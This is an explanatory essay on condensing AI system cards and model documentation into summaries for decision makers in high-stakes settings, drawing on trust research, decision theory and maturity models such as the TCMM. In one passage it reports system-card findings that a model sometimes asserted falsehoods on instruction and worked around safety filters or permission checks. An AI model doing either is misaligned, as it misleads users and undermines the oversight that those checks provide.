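# Summarising the technical profile of an AI system for non-technical decision makers in high-consequence settings

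## Technical records, their readers and calibrated trust

The technical record of an AI system is all the documentation and test evidence about it. Decision makers, the people who approve, buy or rely on a system without being specialists in AI, seldom have the time or training to read that record, so they depend on someone's summary of it. The problem is most serious in high-consequence settings, such as hospitals, defence, nuclear security and parts of government, where a wrong decision can lead to the loss of lives, security or basic rights. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) describes one such reader, an analyst in nuclear nonproliferation (preventing the spread of nuclear weapons) who wants to ask a large language model (a system that generates text, such as Claude or Gemini) about nuclear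 science. Steinmetz, Naugle and their colleagues, most of whom work at Sandia and Los Alamos National Laboratories in the United States, point out that this analyst needs more from the system than a curious student does. The analyst has to know how often the model is wrong on questions of this kind and who else can see what the analyst types.

The obvious place to start is the developer's own account of a leading model, which is usually long. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has 212 pages, and its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has at least 245. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer reads these cards with every major release and admits to skipping parts. In Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security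 Report* (2026), the introduction, the safeguards and the assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse fill 31 pages before the section on cybersecurity.

Other developers publish far less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that some were only a few brief paragraphs long. A hospital comparing two products could easily have hundreds of pages on one and half a page on the other.

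### What a technical record contains

Anthropic's September card is fairly typical. It opens with a four-page executive summary and then covers seven areas of testing. The longest chapter, at 49 pages, is about alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Capabilities take up another 40 pages.

Much of the capabilities chapter consists of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, typically listed beside the scores of earlier and rival models. For example, on a test of finding and fixing errors in molecular biology protocols, Mythos 5.1 scored 70.2% and the earlier Mythos 5 scored 66.6%. These scores are useful for ranking models, but a laboratory manager cannot learn from them which errors the model missed or whether any would have ruined an experiment.

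To judge how far to trust a system, a reader needs to know the circumstances in which it goes wrong, and these are mostly in other chapters. When Mythos 5.1 has to answer factual questions without looking anything up, it declines less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more correct answers and also more incorrect ones. Anthropic also found that it followed instructions to assert something false more often than recent models did, where the harm seemed low. The company's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than one in ten thousand monitored outputs. For a nonproliferation analyst, the finding that the model declines less often probably matters more than most of the benchmark scores, because confident wrong answers look the same as correct ones.

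The card has only about half a page on training data. Anthropic describes the data there as a proprietary mix of material from the public web, datasets that are either openly available or privately held, and artificial data that other AI models produced. The passage names no dataset, so an analyst could not use it to find out whether the model was trained on a particular body of nuclear literature.

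Security gets more space, with nine pages on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. Several chapters discuss safeguards, the measures that stop people from misusing the system, and a newcomer can easily misread these passages because they cover two versions of the same model. Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, has stricter filters than Mythos 5.1 on risky topics such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic ran some tests on one version and some on the other, and marks which it used. A buyer of Fable 5.1 who overlooks the marking may mistake a Mythos 5.1 result for a description of the product they are considering. Fable 5.1's filters will also block some legitimate cybersecurity work, which Anthropic accepts for the sake of caution.

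Anthropic also reports judgements alongside the measurements. It concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", where it had previously said "very low". No formula turns the test results into these words, so a reader who sees only "low" cannot tell how much of the rating is based on measurement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November successor, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that such ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he concedes that most of the resulting decisions are good.

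A hospital committee considering Fable 5.1 for clinical work would find the relevant results in separate parts of the document. The healthcare results cover two benchmarks and fill less than two pages, starting on page 198. The tests for social bias start on page 72 and those for factual errors on page 122. Twenty-seven pages cover model welfare, the question of whether the model might have interests that matter morally, which has little bearing on the committee's decision. The executive summary mentions healthcare once, in a list of areas Anthropic tested, and gives no score for it. After finding every relevant page, the committee would still have to work out how far results on a general health benchmark apply to its own patients and staff.

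How far readers can rely on the record also depends on who ran the evaluations and whether the text has changed since publication. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, although outside groups tested some areas. It corrected the April card the day after releasing it, removing a quotation attributed to the wrong model and revising its account of an outside group's findings. Two days after its release in June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also had a list of corrections, including several figures labelled with the wrong model's name. These corrections were small, but anyone who had summarised the first version of either card would have had to check whether the summary needed correcting too.

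### From model cards to system cards

Documents of this kind started out short. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a brief structured document that accompanies a trained model and states its intended uses, test results and limits. Mamirov and colleagues call that proposal the conceptual baseline for today's documentation. A system card describes the whole system the developer releases, including the filters and other safeguards around the model, and reports tests of what it can do and what harm it could cause.

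The April card for Mythos Preview illustrates where the extra pages come from. Some cover things Anthropic had not tested or described before. That card was the first to include a chapter of staff impressions of the model, about 20 pages long, and a direct assessment of how well the model follows the document setting out its intended values. Other pages fulfil Anthropic's own commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires it to publish a discussion of how any significantly more capable model changes its risk analysis, and the system card is one place to do so. The law also plays a part, since Anthropic tests its models partly under a compliance framework designed to address California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These additions make the public account of the model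 fuller, but few of them make it easier to use for someone who needs it for one particular task.

The short form is still in use but has no standard structure. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documentation they studied, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. More than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture and its evaluation metrics. Only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and about 60% covered unsuitable uses, which are among the first things a hospital or a ministry would ask about. The 100 cards are a small sample from a very large site, and the figures measure whether a topic is present, not whether the information is correct.

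Leading developers also differ in what they emphasise. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documentation of five leading models and found that xAI concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta emphasised environmental footprint and community governance. They attribute the inconsistency to weak incentives. Publication is largely voluntary, thorough documentation takes staff time, and detail can reveal commercial secrets. Developers also face several competing templates, and no authority decides which they should use.

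### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

All this should give a decision maker a justified degree of trust. The research literature uses the word in several senses. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) report in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that the most common definition in work on people and AI comes from John Lee and Katrina See, who wrote about automation in 2004. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". That last condition is essential because trust is only needed when something can go wrong. Steinmetz and colleagues define trust as the user's willingness to let a system's output shape a decision, which is the more convenient definition here.

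A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually serves a given user on a given job, which Steinmetz and colleagues call the target task. The same language model may be trustworthy for summarising meeting notes but untrustworthy for nuclear science, so calling a model trustworthy without specifying a task is incomplete.

People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from whatever evidence reaches them, and they can be wrong. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a user who concludes that a chatbot is highly competent because it keeps producing excellent poetry. Lee and See sorted the evidence into what a system does, how it works and why someone built it. More recently, researchers have used the term "trustworthiness cues" for any information that feeds into the user's assessment, including performance figures and model documentation. A summary of a technical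 record is one such cue. It changes only what the reader believes about the system, so a badly made summary can do harm even when the system is sound.

Reliance is whether the user then accepts, checks or ignores the output. Researchers can observe reliance, for example by counting how often people change their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. They mostly have to ask people about trust, usually with a questionnaire. Trust and reliance can differ. A doctor at the end of a night shift may accept a recommendation she doubts, and an analyst with full confidence in a system may check every answer because office rules require it. Scharowski and colleagues therefore hold that a study which records only behaviour has not measured trust.

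Measuring trust by questionnaire also has pitfalls. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people observe interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and then fill in the questionnaire most used by researchers in this field. Its designers meant its seven items about trust and five about distrust to yield a single score. The answers fitted that scheme poorly, and fitted much better when the researchers treated trust and distrust as separate. If they are separate, a summary could make readers more confident in a system without making them less wary of it, and an experiment that reported one combined score would not separate the two effects.

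Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's trustworthiness on the task at hand. Lee and See introduced the idea of calibrating trust, and in 2021 Alon Jacovi and colleagues called trust warranted when it is calibrated to the system's trustworthiness and unwarranted when it is not. On this view, distrust of a bad system is also warranted, so a summary that puts readers off such a system is successful.

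People can trust an AI system too much or too little. Suppose the nonproliferation analyst, after a month of good answers about reactor physics, asks whether a certain component is subject to export controls, gets a fluent but wrong reply, and copies it unchecked into a briefing. The literature calls the result of such excessive trust misuse or over-reliance. Too little trust leads to disuse or under-reliance. For example, a hospital committee might reject a tool for spotting dangerous drug combinations because it has read news stories about chatbots inventing medical references, even though the tool outperformed the pharmacists in the hospital's own trial. The harm from under-reliance is harder to see, because nobody files an incident report when a patient doesn't receive a warning that the rejected tool would have given.

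The analyst's mistake also shows why a single overall level of trust is not enough. Suppose the model answers 95% of reactor physics questions correctly and 60% of questions on export rules. Its average over equal numbers of both is 77.5%, and an analyst who relied on that figure would trust the model too little on physics and too much on export rules. The stakes also matter. Steinmetz and colleagues note that a user with a low-risk task may reasonably accept a system whose performance is only roughly known, but a user with a high-risk task would not. Trust also changes over time with the user's experience and the system's reputation, so a summary that calibrates trust well at approval may not keep it calibrated.

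The full technical record has gaps and comes largely from the company selling the product. But a summary has no more evidence than this to draw on, and the record is a reasonable standard for judging one. Steinmetz and colleagues propose condensing the evidence into five scores, and other designs use a label or a single page. Each should be judged by whether it can leave readers trusting the system about as much as the full record would warrant.

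## What a summary must preserve for a decision

What a summary must keep from a technical record depends on the decision its reader has to make. A hospital committee decides once whether to adopt a system for reading chest X-rays. A radiologist decides dozens of times a day whether to rely on its markings on a particular X-ray, and someone eventually has to decide whether the hospital should stop using it. These decisions require different facts, so a summary that helps the committee may be of little use to the radiologist.

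Several research groups have interviewed doctors, intelligence analysts and officials about what they want to know. The samples are small, and the information people ask for would not always improve their decisions. Still, the interviews are fairly direct evidence of what readers look for in a summary and often do not find.

### Adopting a system

A committee considering a system needs to know what job it is for, how it compares with current practice, whether the developer tested it on similar cases, where it fails and what it takes to run. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues arrived at a similar list in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), after interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Germany, Poland and Sweden, including physicians, hospital managers, IT staff and developers. They compiled eight questions that potential users put to vendors, covering the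 tool's purpose, its added value over the best existing method, its accuracy, the data that went into it, how the developer validated it, which features of a case drove a given result, its limits and how people might misuse it. Hospital IT experts also asked about data flows and connections to existing systems. The formal analysis covered only the 16 interviews and group discussions from the German site, and partners elsewhere then compared these with their own.

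Writers summarising test results can easily overlook the question about added value. A committee cannot judge a tool that misses 4% of tumours unless it knows what percentage its own radiologists miss. One urologist told Goerss and colleagues that hospitals should also consider what they lose by not using a tool.

The committee also needs to know who has checked what, because users may assume that someone else has done the checking. A radiologist in the same study assumed that a responsible person had vetted every icon on the desktop, and said there was no time to check. Goerss and colleagues argue that current certification rules are poorly suited to AI and leave much of the quality control to users, many of whom don't realise this.

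An accurate AI system can still be the wrong one to adopt. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes a list of questions for AI developers, illustrated with the experiences of intelligence and military users. The list, *ELATE v1.2* (2024), describes a prediction tool that performed well when it had enough data. Real operations could never supply enough, and the programme was cancelled. A summary that reported excellent accuracy but omitted the data requirement would have misled a buyer.

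### Relying on a single output

Someone looking at one output needs to know whether this case resembles those the system handles well, how likely the output is to be wrong, what to do if it is right, and how to check it.

For *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians in the Netherlands and eight people who develop or introduce AI in health care what clinicians need to know about these systems. Most of them thought a clinician should be able to compare a patient with the patients in the training data. One clinician asked whether a model trained only on patients with N1 cancer would still suit a patient with N2 cancer (a grade of spread to the lymph nodes). Clinicians also wanted to know which patients the developer had left out, such as pregnant women or people who are severely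 overweight.

The clinicians were less satisfied with the usual performance figures. Developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), a single number for how well a model ranks patients who have a condition above those who don't, across all possible cut-offs. But a doctor has to act at one cut-off, where the relevant figures are sensitivity, the share of sick patients the model catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. One clinician said that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be poor if the balance between sensitivity and specificity is wrong for the question at hand. Another could work out what each metric meant but not whether the value was good. The clinicians wanted someone to tell them when a result was good enough to base a treatment on.

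Radiologists in Thailand had somewhat different priorities. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists, all of whom had used AI on chest X-rays for four years. The radiologists mainly wanted a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay showing where the system suspects an abnormality, and a confidence level for each finding. They also wanted to know which findings the system is good and bad at. The Dutch clinicians' concern with the training population was much less prominent. A likely reason is that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at the film again. A doctor given a predicted survival rate can't check it this way and can only ask whether it applies to the patient. If so, what a summary needs to contain depends partly on how easily its reader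 can check the system's output.

Senior officials are further from the data and can check little themselves. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues interviewed 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials in the UK, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an invented election security scenario using the output of a fictitious AI classifier. A minority of the senior officials asked about the system's history, evaluation or training. All 16 were uneasy about models that nobody could interpret, and wanted confirmation from other sources. They were generally more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had found the cause. They knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

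Users also need to know how to interpret a system's output, which error rates don't show. MITRE describes a junior member of the military who didn't know that a system always recommended the most dangerous threat it could not completely rule out, wherever in the world it was operating, and who nearly set off an unnecessary emergency. In another case, users of a mapping tool believed its output was correct but stopped trusting it because they could not tell whether a red area meant they should avoid it altogether or only be more alert there. In both cases, one sentence on how to read the output would have been more useful than a more precise accuracy figure.

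### Knowing when to stop

To decide when to stop using an AI system, a user needs to know how often it erred at the time of approval and how much worse it can get before somebody should act. The user also needs to know whether the developer has updated the system, whether the incoming cases have changed, and what they would use instead. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases, as the data they received in use drifted from their training data.

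The interviews contain less about stopping the use of an AI system than about adopting it or using it day to day. None of the eight questions that Goerss and colleagues compiled deals with what happens after purchase. This may be because the researchers were mostly asking how to get AI into use.

Users do notice when things go wrong. The Thai radiologists had learned that their systems kept mistaking nipple shadows, electrocardiogram leads or bone for disease, and they rechecked the findings they knew to be unreliable. They wanted an easy way to report such errors. One intelligence user in MITRE's collection abandoned a search tool because it returned too many irrelevant results. Another group kept their system but began going through every line of data before running it, which took a lot of effort. A third user gained confidence in a mediocre algorithm because its results were consistently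 imperfect, so the user could tell whether it was working normally.

A summary written at approval can help users judge later errors by giving the baseline error rate, the version of the system it describes and the error rate at which they should reconsider using the system. Without this information, a radiologist who sees three mistakes in a week cannot tell whether the system has deteriorated or has always made this many.

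### Where developers' documents differ

Developers tend to describe the model, but users ask about the case in front of them. The model cards that Mamirov and colleagues examined covered architecture and evaluation metrics far more often than unsuitable uses. Mingels and colleagues showed 16 participants the same model in three formats: a model card; Model Facts, a compact overview for clinicians that borrows from the fact boxes on medicines; and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models in journals. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most. But Model Facts omitted the size of the training data and the criteria for including patients, which were in TRIPOD-AI, and participants considered no format sufficient alone. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have influenced the ranking.

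Reluctance to disclose only partly explains the gap. The AI experts in the Dutch study admitted that sections on limitations are often vague, and said that a developer without clinical training can hardly judge which limitations are critical. They also admitted that developers prioritise a high AUC for the whole population over clinical usefulness. In the Thai study, the AI experts proposed showing users more about the training data and the model's origin, along with written explanations resembling short radiology reports, while the radiologists asked developers not to clutter the screen.

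The pattern is similar outside medicine. In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals with experience of AI or autonomous systems, including former military personnel and government scientists. They concluded that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Four of the 18 saw no need to go into technical details, and more participants asked about the data than about the inner workings. Five said the explanations they received were always too superficial or too detailed. One recalled companies promoting AI when "no one wanted to talk about the warts or the limitations".

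But the evidence on explanations is mixed. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022), Dorton and Harper collected incidents in which intelligence professionals had gained or lost trust in an AI system, and found that explainability and performance were the most prominent factors. An explanation can increase trust without improving the decision, so this finding doesn't show whether a summary should include one. There is even less evidence about analysts who use large general-purpose models. In *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, Dreslin and Baweja wrote that it remained unclear how analysts use the uncertainty information such models produce, and planned interviews to find out.

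Many interviewees also wanted a person to talk to. Hoffman and colleagues' participants sought out engineers and other users when the documents did not help. The British officials considered it essential to have a technical expert present, and Hughes and colleagues recommend short optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings. These readers probably lacked, among other things, the chance to ask follow-up questions, which no document can provide.

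### A test for summaries

In decision theory, a summary is enough for a decision if the best action given the summary is also the best action given the full record. This test is stricter than listing everything that users say they want, which soon produces a list as long as the record.

Let *r* be the record and *s* a summary of it. Many different records could lead to the same *s*. Let *L(a, r)* be the loss that a reader who has fully understood *r* should expect from action *a*. A reader with the record can choose the action with the lowest expected loss for that *r*. A reader with only the summary has to choose one action for all the records that could lie behind *s*, and the best choice is the one with the lowest average loss, weighting each record by how likely it is. If that action also has the lowest expected loss for every one of those records, the summary is sufficient. Otherwise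 the reader will sometimes choose the wrong action, and the resulting increase in average loss measures how far the summary falls short.

To apply the test, one can imagine two records that would produce the same summary and ask whether a well-informed reader would act differently on them. A one-page summary that gives a tool's AUC but not the age of the patients in its trials could be identical for a tool tested on adults and one tested on children. A children's hospital should treat these tools very differently, so the summary is inadequate for that hospital. By the same test, a summary for a committee buying an X-ray tool can safely omit a great deal, including a system card's entire chapter on model welfare.

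Whether a summary is sufficient always depends on the decision and on what the person making it stands to lose, so nobody can judge this by comparing the summary with the record alone.

### Two systems with one grade

A small example shows how much the user's losses matter. Suppose one system errs in 1% of cases and another in 4%. Both have the same grade, such as a maturity level or another coarse rating, and a user who sees the grade is equally likely to have either system. The user can either rely on each output or check it. Checking incurs a loss of 1 and always catches an error in time. Relying incurs no loss unless the output is wrong.

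Suppose first that an error costs 20. Relying on the better system then costs an average of 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 per output, and relying on the worse one costs 0.04 × 20 = 0.80. Both cost less than checking, so a user would rely on either system whether they had the full record or only the grade. The grade is therefore enough for this decision.

Now suppose that an error costs 50. Relying on the better system costs an average of 0.50 per output, which is less than the cost of checking, 1. Relying on the worse one costs 2.00, so the user should check its outputs. With the full record, the average cost is (0.50 + 1)/2 = 0.75. A user with only the grade has to work with the average error rate of 2.5%. Relying would cost 0.025 × 50 = 1.25, so this user checks everything, at a cost of 1 per output. Having only the grade raises the average cost per output by a third, even though the grade is accurate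 and the user responds to it sensibly.

| Cost of an error | Best action, 1% system | Best action, 4% system | Best action on the grade alone | Average cost with full record | Average cost with grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | rely | rely | rely | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30 | rely | check | rely | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 50 | rely | check | check | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 200 | check | check | check | 1.00 | 1.00 |

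The user should check an output whenever the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error exceeds 1. This means checking the worse system once an error costs more than 25, and the better system once it costs more than 100. The grade is therefore harmless for users whose errors cost less than 25 or more than 100. Between 25 and 40, it leads users to rely too much on the worse system, and between 40 and 100, to check the better one needlessly. The loss is greatest at 40, at 0.30 per output.

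A label as short as the grade could preserve what the user whose errors cost 50 needs to know. That user's dividing line is an error rate of 2%, so "under 2%" or "over 2%" would be enough. Users with other costs need a different dividing line, but printing the error rate itself would serve all of them.

A grade may be enough for deciding whether to rely on a system but not for deciding when to stop. The user whose errors cost 20 should start checking when the error rate passes 5%. At approval, this user can rely on either of two systems with error rates of 1% and 4%, so giving them the same grade does no harm. If both rates later rise by two percentage points, the first system is still worth relying on at 3%, but the second, at 6%, is not. The user can't tell from the shared grade that the second system had less room to deteriorate.

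Users could work out from experience which system they have, but this is slow. The user whose errors cost 50 would have to check 23 outputs in a row without finding a mistake before it made sense to rely on the system. By then the odds that it is the better system would be just over two to one.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell proved a general result that covers this example. *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) presents the result, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gives a new proof that no longer requires the number of possible outcomes to be finite. Blackwell uses "experiment" to mean any source of signals about something unknown, which includes an AI system's test record. A garbling is the result of processing the signal without observing the unknown thing again, for example by merging categories, dropping details or adding random noise. Any summary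 made from the test record alone is therefore a garbling of it.

By Blackwell's theorem, one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision maker, whatever their possible losses and prior beliefs, exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. As QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* puts it, "a garbling cannot restore what it discards". Half of the theorem is easy to see, because anyone who has the record could write the summary themselves and act on it alone. They can therefore always match the reader of the summary, and sometimes they can do better.

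A numerical example in the lecture translates easily into a test report. Suppose a system is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound system gets a pass 60% of the time, an unclear result 30% and a fail 10%. For a faulty system the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. The summary has room only for "pass" or "fail", so its writer tosses a coin to decide how to report an unclear result. Given a clear pass in the test record, the probability that the system is sound is 6/7, or about 86%. Given only a "pass" in the summary, it is 75%, because some of those passes were unclear results decided by the coin.

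A summary can be enough for one reader but not for another, depending on how certain each must be before acting. A ministry that requires 80% certainty before adopting a system would adopt it if the record showed a clear pass, but could never do so based on the summary. A ministry that requires 90% could not adopt it based on either document, so it would lose nothing by relying on the summary.

The other half of the theorem matters when designing a standard summary. Suppose one page reports error rates but not the population in the tests, and another reports the population but not the error rates. Neither page can be derived from the other, so some decision makers would be better off with the first and others with the second. Comparing the information in the two pages therefore cannot establish which is better, and the designer has to choose whose decisions the summary is meant to serve.

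Each further round of summarising loses more information. Hughes and colleagues propose that intelligence analysts start with several technical measures of an AI model, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data. The analysts would reduce these to two measures, accuracy and consistency over time, then combine them into one confidence rating, which would help determine the standard phrases about likelihood that officials read. An erratic model with high accuracy could end up with the same rating as a steady model with lower accuracy. This may matter little to an official who only needs to know how far to believe one assessment, but it would matter a good deal to an analyst deciding how to check the model, because steady errors are easier to learn and allow for. That is a good reason to leave the analyst responsible for evaluating the underlying measures, as Hughes and colleagues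 do.

The theorem applies only to summaries drawn entirely from the record. If a hospital's own physicist adds the results of a local trial, the summary is no longer a garbling of the developer's documents and may well be more useful than all of them.

### Readers who cannot use the full record

Blackwell's theorem assumes a reader who absorbs the whole record without time or effort and draws the right conclusions from it, and no such reader exists. Hughes and colleagues describe officials as short of time, and mention evidence to the UK's Covid-19 inquiry that the then prime minister, Boris Johnson, had struggled with statistics and charts. In their exercise, the participants with technical expertise led the discussion and others dropped out of parts of it. One official said they knew too little about AI to feel confident making a decision. One interviewee warned that more detail could even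 do harm, because a long description of an AI tool might lead officials to give it too much weight and disregard other sources.

The objection is correct, and the two-system example shows when it matters. Suppose the user whose errors cost 50 has the full record but sometimes mistakes one system for the other without realising it. This is a realistic mistake when one document reports tests on two versions of a model, as Anthropic's September card does. If the user has the better system and misreads the record, they check needlessly, at a cost of 1 instead of 0.50. If they have the worse system, they rely on it, at a cost of 2 instead of 1. When the chance of a mix-up is *q*, the average cost is 0.75 + 0.75*q*. Once *q* exceeds one third, the average cost rises above 1 and the user would have done better with the crude grade.

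Reading the full record also takes time. For this user, it saves the equivalent of 0.25 checks per output compared with the grade. If studying it takes as much effort as 500 checks, the user recovers that effort only after 2,000 outputs. An analyst who asks a model a few dozen questions a year would be right not to read it.

This is consistent with Blackwell, because a committee member who skims 200 pages in half an hour is also working from a garbling of the record, made up of whatever happened to catch their eye. A summary by someone who has read everything can easily be better. The useful comparison is between the summary and what the reader would otherwise have learned from the record in the time available, and only experiments with real readers can measure the difference.

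Relying on a summary gives its writer some power over the decision. Whoever chose the grade in the example determined that a user for whom an error costs 50 would check everything, probably without knowing that such a user existed. A writer who knows the readers can ask them beforehand what an error and a check would cost them, and set the dividing lines to match. A developer writing for thousands of unknown customers cannot do this, and would do better to print the error rate for each type of task and say where to find the details in the record, so that a customer with unusual costs can look them up or ask an expert to.

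## How the Trust Calibration Maturity Model scores a system

The Trust Calibration Maturity Model (TCMM) condenses the technical record of an AI system into five scores for one target task. Each score is a maturity level from 1 to 4 that reflects how thoroughly someone has studied or built a property of the system, such as its performance or security. Maturity levels do not include error rates, so Steinmetz and colleagues suggest presenting the scores alongside performance figures.

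The approach comes from engineering, where organisations have graded the maturity of hardware, software and simulations for decades. Much of the TCMM's design comes from two older scales, NASA's Technology Readiness Levels and Sandia's Predictive Capability Maturity Model for computer simulations.

### Technology Readiness Levels

A Technology Readiness Level (TRL) is a rating from 1 to 9 of how close a technology is to routine use. According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first scale, which had seven levels, in 1974, and the agency adopted a nine-level version in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes the nine levels for NASA's technology planners, who had to compare very different kinds of technology on one scale.

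The levels describe a technology's progress from the laboratory to space. At level 1, researchers have only observed a basic principle, such as how the strength of a new fibre varies with temperature. At level 2 they have thought of a use for it, and at level 3 laboratory work has shown that the central idea is sound. Engineers then test the components together, in a laboratory for level 4 and in realistic conditions for level 5. A new material for solar cells, for example, reaches level 5 when engineers test a solar array made from it in a vacuum chamber under simulated sunlight. At level 6 a prototype works in a relevant environment, and at level 7 a prototype at or near full scale works in space. At level 8 the finished system has qualified for flight, and at level 9 it has flown successfully on a mission.

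A technology readiness level (TRL) indicates in what setting a technology has been shown to work and how finished it was at the time. It helps managers decide whether to risk putting a new technology on a spacecraft. Mankins notes that demonstrations at levels 6 and 7 are done more to give managers confidence than to meet research needs.

The TCMM scores one specified version of an AI system. Similarly, an upgrade does not inherit the level of the system it belongs to. If engineers design a new engine for a launch vehicle that is already flying, the engine starts at whatever level its own tests justify.

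Technology readiness levels (TRLs) suit hardware better than software. *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano, 2007) describes two studies, one on off-the-shelf software and one on simulation software. Both concluded that the levels would need significant changes.

### The Predictive Capability Maturity Model

Engineers use simulations to assess systems in conditions they cannot test, including some relevant to the safety of nuclear weapons. Like a hospital committee with a system card, a manager who has to act on the results faces evidence that is too technical to judge directly. Oberkampf and colleagues designed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM) to summarise for programme managers and other decision makers how much work has gone into a simulation.

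The PCMM's developers had tried earlier scales, including TRLs and a well-known one for software development, and found the scores hard to interpret. It was often unclear whether a score described the process of building a simulation or the quality of its results, so the PCMM scores only the process.

The Predictive Capability Maturity Model for simulations has six elements. Two concern how faithfully the simulation represents an object's shape and physics. Code verification checks for programming errors, and solution verification checks for numerical errors and human mistakes in running the simulation. Model validation compares predictions with experiments. The sixth element covers how thoroughly the team has quantified the uncertainty in its predictions and identified the inputs that contribute most to it.

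Each element receives a level from 0 to 3. At level 0, the assessment rests almost entirely on the judgement of the people who built the simulation, and at level 3 independent reviewers have examined formal evidence. For model validation, a team at level 0 has made few if any comparisons with measurements. At level 1 it has made some, but of quantities or conditions that are not directly relevant to the application. Level 2 requires comparisons for some key quantities. Level 3 requires them for all the important quantities, in conditions very similar to those of the application. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

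People with detailed knowledge of an element should score it, recording its actual state rather than one that is "nearly" attained or would look good in a programme review. When a team has met only some of the requirements for a level, the assessors can award a fraction, such as 1.5. The validation and uncertainty scores can each be at most two levels above the lower of the two verification scores, because a comparison with experiments means little if the code may be faulty.

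Oberkampf and colleagues observed that users often took a rising score to mean that the predictions had become more accurate. In their example, a team that had not studied uncertainty scored 0 for it. The team then ran multiple simulations and found that variation in the strength of welded joints had a large effect. Its score rose to 1. The predictions were no more accurate than before, but the decision maker benefited from knowing about the welds.

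They also strongly advise against combining the six scores into one, which they compare to calculating the strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links. But they expect managers to demand a single figure anyway, so they recommend always giving the minimum and maximum alongside the average. In their example, a system with four subsystems has 24 scores, with a minimum of 0, an average of 1.1 and a maximum of 2. The minimum shows that something has had almost no checking.

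The levels do not measure whether the simulation is good enough. Oberkampf and colleagues want assessors to score first and compare the scores with the project's requirements afterwards, so that the requirements do not influence the scoring. In one example the six scores are 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the required levels are 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the largest shortfall is three levels, for uncertainty. They found it difficult to work out what a project required, but trying to do so started useful conversations between the people building a simulation and its customers, typically design engineers or decision makers.

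Sandia has used the PCMM mainly for simulations that support nuclear weapons work, according to Hills, Witkowski and colleagues in *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*. Swiler and Knupp write in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* that anyone presenting the scores must also discuss the supporting evidence.

### From seven dimensions to five

The TCMM applies the same idea to AI systems. Steinmetz (2024) presented an early version in *Trust Maturity Model for AI Systems*, a poster about research for nuclear nonproliferation. Steinmetz aimed to turn an existing framework for thinking about trust into something people could score. This version had seven dimensions: performance, robustness, bias, transparency, security, safety and usability. As an example, Steinmetz rated ChatGPT 3.5 on a general set of science questions for use in high-consequence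 settings.

In the 2025 paper, Steinmetz and colleagues combined bias with robustness, and safety with security, leaving five dimensions. This shortens the table but makes the scoring harsher. A system with strong safeguards against misuse but weak protection of its users' data would have received two different scores in the 2024 version, but now receives one low score.

### Naming the user and the task

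Scoring starts with identifying the system, its user and the target task. Steinmetz and colleagues distinguish the target task from the user's own task, which is usually larger. In their first example, a nonproliferation analyst has to assess from reports of site visits whether a country is keeping to its agreements. The AI system only answers questions about nuclear science that come up along the way, and the scores apply only to that task.

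The system also needs a precise description. The analyst's system is ChatGPT running GPT-4 Turbo without web access, which matters because this version cannot cite sources for its claims. Scores could differ for a version with web access or for the same version on a different task, so an organisation that uses one system for several purposes may need several sets of scores.

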